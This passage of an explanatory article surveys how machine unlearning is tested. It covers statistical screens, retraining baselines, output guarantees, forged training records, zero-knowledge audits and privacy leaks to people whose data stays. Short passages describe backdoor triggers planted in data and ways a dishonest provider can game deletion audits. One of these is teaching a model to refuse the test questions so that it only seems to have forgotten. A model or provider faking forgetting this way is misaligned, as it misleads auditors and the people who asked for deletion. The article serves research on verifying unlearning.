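All these checks are harder for a large language model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect measures and benchmarks because retraining such a model is infeasible. *Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute for a retrained model and disclosing what it is.

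For fine-tuning data, Gulati and Wunder point out that the tester can validate the test by retraining for a representative sample of requests instead of every one.

Another approach does without retrained models altogether. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, look for a pattern that training leaves in a whole group of samples:

1. The tester takes a few hundred or more samples from the forget set and splits them at random into two halves.
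2. The tester runs the unlearned model on both halves and records the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces.
3. The tester computes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence between the two sets of activations, and repeats this 200 times with one half reshuffled.
4. The tester does the same for a group of samples known to be in the training data and a group known not to be.
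5. If the forget set's values are distributed more like those of the unseen group, the model passes.

The result may reflect how widely the activations are spread, rather than the dependence the researchers expected between the activations of samples that shaped the same weights. Because the halves are paired at random, the average HSIC over all shuffles depends only on the spread within each half. An algorithm that changes this spread could therefore affect the result without removing any memory.

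The test works on retrained image classifiers. On a ResNet-18 retrained without 10% of CIFAR-10, it sorted groups of 1,000 samples into seen and unseen with an F1 score of 0.95. With a smaller network and groups of 400, the score fell to 0.61, little better than guessing. The test therefore suits large forget sets rather than a few photographs of one person.

The researchers then tested four unlearning methods on groups of 1,000 forgotten samples:

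| Method | Groups classified as unseen | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 87.0% | 93.3% |
| Random labels | 84.0% | 98.6% |
| SalUn | 52.4% | 98.5% |
| Sparsity | 50.8% | 90.6% |
| Unroll | 3.0% | 99.2% |

An ordinary membership attack did about equally well against retraining and Unroll, so this test exposed a failure that the attack missed. But a model can pass the test without matching a retrained one. Training on random labels passed almost as often as retraining did, yet the resulting model labelled 98.6% of the forget set correctly, over five points more than a retrained model. The test measures whether forgotten samples look more like unseen or seen ones, a looser standard than Game 3's. The researchers also warn that it may not distinguish unlearning from general deterioration of the model. They tried it only on image classifiers and one image generator.

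The screen of Yang and Yeung was designed for language models and also needs no retrained model. For each forgotten fact and each never-learned fact, the tester computes

change = loss of the unlearned model − loss of the base model

where the base model is the language model before it learned any of the invented facts. A model fails if the changes for forgotten facts are clearly lower than those for never-learned ones. In a final check with new wordings, the model that had learned the facts failed in all 45 cases, and the retrained model passed in 44. These are strong controls, but passing still means only that the test found no clear memory. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed the main screen, only 28% treated the forgotten facts like never-learned ones to within 0.93 nats. A company also needs a base model from before the data came in, and for data from a model's original training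 it may not have one.

The screen fails when the retained data makes the forgotten facts easy to guess. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, the retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten questions, while never-learned questions had a loss of about 8. All 16 unlearned models failed in each of three runs, because no reasonable amount of forgetting could raise their loss to that of the never-learned questions. Yang and Yeung prove, under some assumptions, that no method can avoid this problem if it uses only the unlearned models' scores and never-learned facts. Two situations can look identical by those measures even though a retrained model would know the fact in one and not in the other.

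To recognise such facts beforehand, they suggest putting the supporting evidence from the retained data into the base model's prompt and checking how well the model then predicts the fact. If it does nearly as well as the original model, a retrained model would probably know the fact too. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the retrained and original models. Its average error was 1.7 nats, so a tester can use it to tell when not to trust the screen, but not as a replacement for the retrained model's answers.

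## Whether a retrained model is the right standard

If an unlearning algorithm matched retraining perfectly, its models would have the same distribution as retrained ones, and no adversary could tell the two apart better than by guessing. Researchers disagree about how valuable this would be. Some define unlearning as exactly this match. Others object that a retrained model can still produce what someone wanted removed, and that retraining can expose people who never asked for a deletion.

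### The case for retraining

Yoon, Jun and No defend the standard in *Position*, arguing mainly that retraining gives a deletion request a definite meaning. Suppose someone asks a company to make its language model forget Stephen King. The request might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, and the company has to choose. A request to delete 500 listed documents involves no such choice, because the target is whatever model training produces without them.

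The comparison also isolates the documents' effects, including those nobody thought to test for. If two groups of models come from the same training program and differ only in whether they trained on the documents, any systematic difference between them is due to the documents. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. The developer's model gets better at mathematics in general, and the other company demands that its data be unlearned. If the developer teaches the model to refuse the questions in that dataset, it will seem to have forgotten everything when tested on them, even though it has kept the skill. A retrained model would lack whatever part of the skill came from the dataset, so a properly unlearned model must lack that part too. The unlearned model may keep any skill it would have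 learned from other data.

Critics object that nobody can afford to retrain a large model. Defenders of this standard reply that a goal can be well defined without being practical. Developers who have neither a retrained model nor a reasonable substitute should claim something weaker than unlearning.

### What a retrained model can still produce

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what language models know after retraining. The experiment had four steps:

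1. They trained models of several sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.
4. They gave the new model the same openings.

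The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The researchers checked a random few of these and found near-copies of each in the training data. When a stricter filter removed every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the sequences the models could still complete were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% applies only to text that the first model could already reproduce. Such text is more likely than most to have near-copies, so the figure for ordinary documents would probably be much lower.

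In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) describe an image generator, CommonCanvas-XL-C, that draws a recognisable SpongeBob SquarePants on request, although its developers trained it only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. The researchers think it probably learned the character's features from licensed photographs that happened to show them. They also cite a language model that retained details from the Harry Potter books, but its developers had used approximate unlearning instead of retraining, so this is weak evidence against using a retrained model as the standard.

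Yoon and colleagues reply that such cases are not failures of unlearning, because the model learned the information from data that the company is allowed to use. If a company's model must never output the information, whatever its source, the company needs a rule that restricts the model's outputs.

The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on the list of data to delete. Liu and colleagues also constructed training texts that shared no long run of tokens with a chosen passage, for example by randomly replacing many of its tokens or changing the case of its letters. After a little fine-tuning on these disguised copies, models could recite the original passage. A company could therefore delete a passage, keep disguised copies, retrain and pass the guessing game perfectly with a model that still recites the text. The game cannot detect that the forget set is too small, because it only compares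 the model with one retrained without that set.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different problems. They call the first *untraining*, which means removing the influence of particular examples. They reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Each has a retrained model as its target, but the two models train on different data. With A for the training algorithm, D for the full dataset and F for the forget set, the targets are

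untraining: A(D without F)

unlearning: A(D without every example of the concept, whether or not it is in F)

They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes that has many circles and few stars. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it trained on many others, but it no longer recognises the star. After perfect unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars.

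Someone who withdraws a personal photograph is asking for untraining, while a developer who wants a model to be unable to help build a biological weapon is asking for unlearning, because any collection of dangerous documents includes only some of what the model could have learned from. A developer who has found only some of the poisoned examples in a dataset is also asking for unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which algorithms designed for a complete list of corrupted examples failed badly when the list was partial.

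The guessing game, as Naderloui and colleagues define it, tests untraining. An adversary might find no trace of the listed weapons documents even though the model still has all the dangerous knowledge, which it learned from similar documents. A tester could adapt Game 3 by drawing the target samples from the whole concept and, when the coin lands tails, answering with a model retrained without any example of that concept. But someone would first have to find every example, and some abilities have no natural set of examples. An image model can learn to detect edges from almost any photograph, so there is no sensible retrained model to compare it with.

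### Guarantees about outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues would drop the retrained model and make a promise about outputs instead. Someone first chooses a rule that classifies each output as acceptable or unacceptable. Unlearning then succeeds if

Pr[acceptable output on the kind of data to be kept] ≥ 1 − α

Pr[unacceptable output on the kind of data to be forgotten] ≥ β

If the rule is that a label must be correct, then with α = 0.05 and β = 0.90 a classifier has to be right on at least 95% of the first kind of image and wrong on at least 90% of the second. For rules about copyright or private information, developers can define "unacceptable" differently, but must still express the goal as these two probabilities. They can check the result on labelled samples without retraining.

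The researchers' first objection to the retraining standard is that similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. They reversed the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This moved the full set of weights by less than 2%, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. They also object that retrained models can still misbehave, as with SpongeBob. The remaining objection, forging, comes up below.

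This is another reason not to judge unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights, but it doesn't affect the guessing game. The definition of indistinguishability that Alkhatib and colleagues themselves quote compares distributions of models. As mentioned earlier, an (ε, δ) bound on the models also holds for anything computed from them, including their answers. So if retrained models produce some unwanted output with probability p, the corresponding probability for unlearned models is at most

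e^ε × p + δ

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and p = 1%, the limit is about 1.1%. A tight certificate is therefore a guarantee about outputs if p is known. The certificate doesn't help if p is high because retrained models themselves misbehave. SpongeBob illustrates this objection.

Alkhatib and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for their first objection. They compared maps of the image regions that most influenced two classifiers, one retrained and one unlearned with a certified method. The maps looked clearly different. But two retrained models can also differ from each other, so comparing one model of each kind can't test a claim about distributions.

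The certificate also uses a different reference. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, requires only that unlearned models resemble the output of *some* procedure that never uses the forget set. The paper mostly uses a procedure that trains on the retain set and then runs the same unlearning algorithm, including its noise, with nothing to forget. An algorithm that sets every weight to zero satisfies this version of the definition perfectly, because it produces the same useless model whether or not the original trained on the forget set. Such a certificate rules out a trace of the deleted data, but it doesn't guarantee that the model behaves like an ordinary retrained one.

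Output guarantees can also conflict with privacy. Suppose the forget set consists of assorted ordinary photographs, and the rule again requires the classifier to get at least 90% of them wrong. A perfectly retrained model would fail, because it would label most of them correctly. A model that passed would make the forgotten photographs stand out, because it would get them wrong and similar ones right. Alkhatib and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and warn against giving every forgotten input the same fixed answer. They see protection against attacks on the training data as separate, complementary work.

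They also concede that data-protection law mainly governs how companies process data, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy it. A guarantee measured on ordinary inputs can also fail when someone searches for inputs that break it. Output guarantees are better suited to a developer who wants to stop a model from drawing SpongeBob than to a person who wants every trace of a photograph removed.

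### Forged training records

A company that claims to have retrained its model might offer its training record as proof. The record lists the model's weights after each training step and the batch of examples used in that step. A verifier can recompute the steps and check that the results match within a small tolerance, which is needed because different machines round differently.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a company could forge such a record without changing the model:

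1. The company finds every step whose batch contained the photograph it was supposed to delete.
2. For each of these steps, it draws many alternative batches from the remaining data and computes the change in weights that each would have caused.
3. It replaces the original batch in the record with the one whose change is closest.
4. It presents the edited record together with the original model.

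This is possible because a training step depends only on the average change computed from its batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. If the differences are within the verifier's tolerance, the record appears to show that the company never trained on the photograph.

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that indistinguishability is an ineffective goal because a company can fake proof of it. Thudi and colleagues drew the narrower conclusion that unlearning is a property of a procedure and not of one finished model. A model that gives the white cat in snow a confidence of 0.55 could have come from training with or without the photograph. The guessing game can account for this by comparing many runs of unlearning with many runs of retraining. A forged record shows only that some sequence of batches without the photograph leads to nearly the same model. Ordinary retraining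 picks its batches at random and would almost never pick that sequence.

Forging is also harder than it first seemed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding differences that occur when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a suitably small tolerance would notice them. In theory, a forger could look for a batch of images with valid pixel values and labels that reproduces a step exactly, but the researchers suspect that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

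In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a randomly drawn data point would almost never closely imitate a given training step. But a forger searches for such points deliberately, so their rarity makes forging difficult but not impossible.

### When the auditor has to trust the challenger

Game 3 relies on an honest challenger. This is reasonable when researchers test their own algorithms, but a company under investigation has a motive to cheat. It could answer with the same model whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the adversary could do no better than guess. It could also retrain properly for the audit while giving its customers a model made with a cheaper method. The adversary sees only the outputs it receives, so it could not detect either trick.

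Users could try to check for themselves by planting a backdoor in their data. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that triggers an unusual response from any model that trained on it. If the model still gives that response after a deletion request, the provider has not removed the data's influence. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can game these checks too.

The most direct solution is for the auditor to be the challenger, using the company's data and code. The auditor would still have to confirm that the model customers use came from that code. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a company supplies mathematical evidence that it ran a particular program. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops this idea with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data it used. The system includes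 defences against two known forging methods, which either sample alternative batches at random or replace deleted examples with their nearest neighbours in the same class.

A proof of this kind can show that a company ran the algorithm it named, but not that the algorithm makes the model forget anything. To check that, the auditor still needs the guessing game or a certificate, unless the algorithm is simply retraining from scratch.

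### Harm to people whose data stays

Even an honest company that retrains perfectly can expose people who did not ask for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand), which is 40 thousand. Alice, who earns 60 thousand, asks the company to delete her data. Four salaries remain, and by the common convention of taking the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30 thousand, which reveals the exact salary of someone who did not ask for deletion.

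A median always reveals somebody's value, so one could blame the median rather than the deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task that a company can perform privately once, but not after repeated deletions. The dataset contains ordinary records and some blank ones, which the attacker has contributed. The number of blank records works like a page number, telling the program which page from a long list of questions to answer. Each question asks how many of the ordinary records fall in a certain group. The attack then goes as follows:

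1. The program answers the questions on one page, adding enough noise to hide any individual record.
2. The attacker asks the company to delete a few of the blank records.
3. The company honours the request and runs the program again on the remaining data. Because the page number has changed, the program answers new questions about the same people.
4. The attacker repeats this until it has answers to every question on the list.

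The pages are safe individually but not together. Earlier work had shown that an attacker with approximate answers to enough overlapping questions of this kind can work out almost every record, unless the noise is so large that the answers are useless. The number of blank records the attacker needs must grow with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The result applies to any algorithm that stays accurate on this task after each deletion, including perfect retraining.

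The task is artificial, but the researchers also demonstrate a leak in k-means clustering, a common method that divides data into groups and publishes the centre of each. In their simulations, the data are points on a line, the program forms two groups, and the attacker controls some of the points. Deleting a point on the far right moves the right-hand centre to the left, which can pull a borderline point out of the left-hand group. The attacker can then calculate that point's exact value from the change in the left-hand centre. This happened several times during the simulated deletions.

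Game 3 can't detect this kind of leak because each release is exactly what retraining would produce, and the information comes from comparing releases. The before-and-after attacks described earlier used such comparisons to expose people who had chosen to have their data deleted, whereas these attacks expose everyone else.

Cohen and colleagues propose an additional standard called undeleted-safe. It requires that someone who has only the first release and the deleted values could simulate all the later releases, so the later releases reveal nothing further about the people who remain.

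An unlearning method can sometimes meet this standard and match retraining too. Suppose a company publishes the sum of everyone's numbers plus some random noise. When Alice leaves, it subtracts her number from the published figure. The result has the same distribution as a new noisy sum without Alice, so this is exact unlearning. Because the noise is unchanged, an observer who knows Alice's number learns nothing new about anyone else. If the company had drawn fresh noise after each deletion, the observer could have averaged many releases to remove most of the noise.

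A company can be undeleted-safe without deleting anything. Cohen and colleagues point out that a company meets the standard if it publishes a median once and then ignores every deletion request. The standard protects the people who stay, so those who leave still need a separate test of whether their data's influence is gone.
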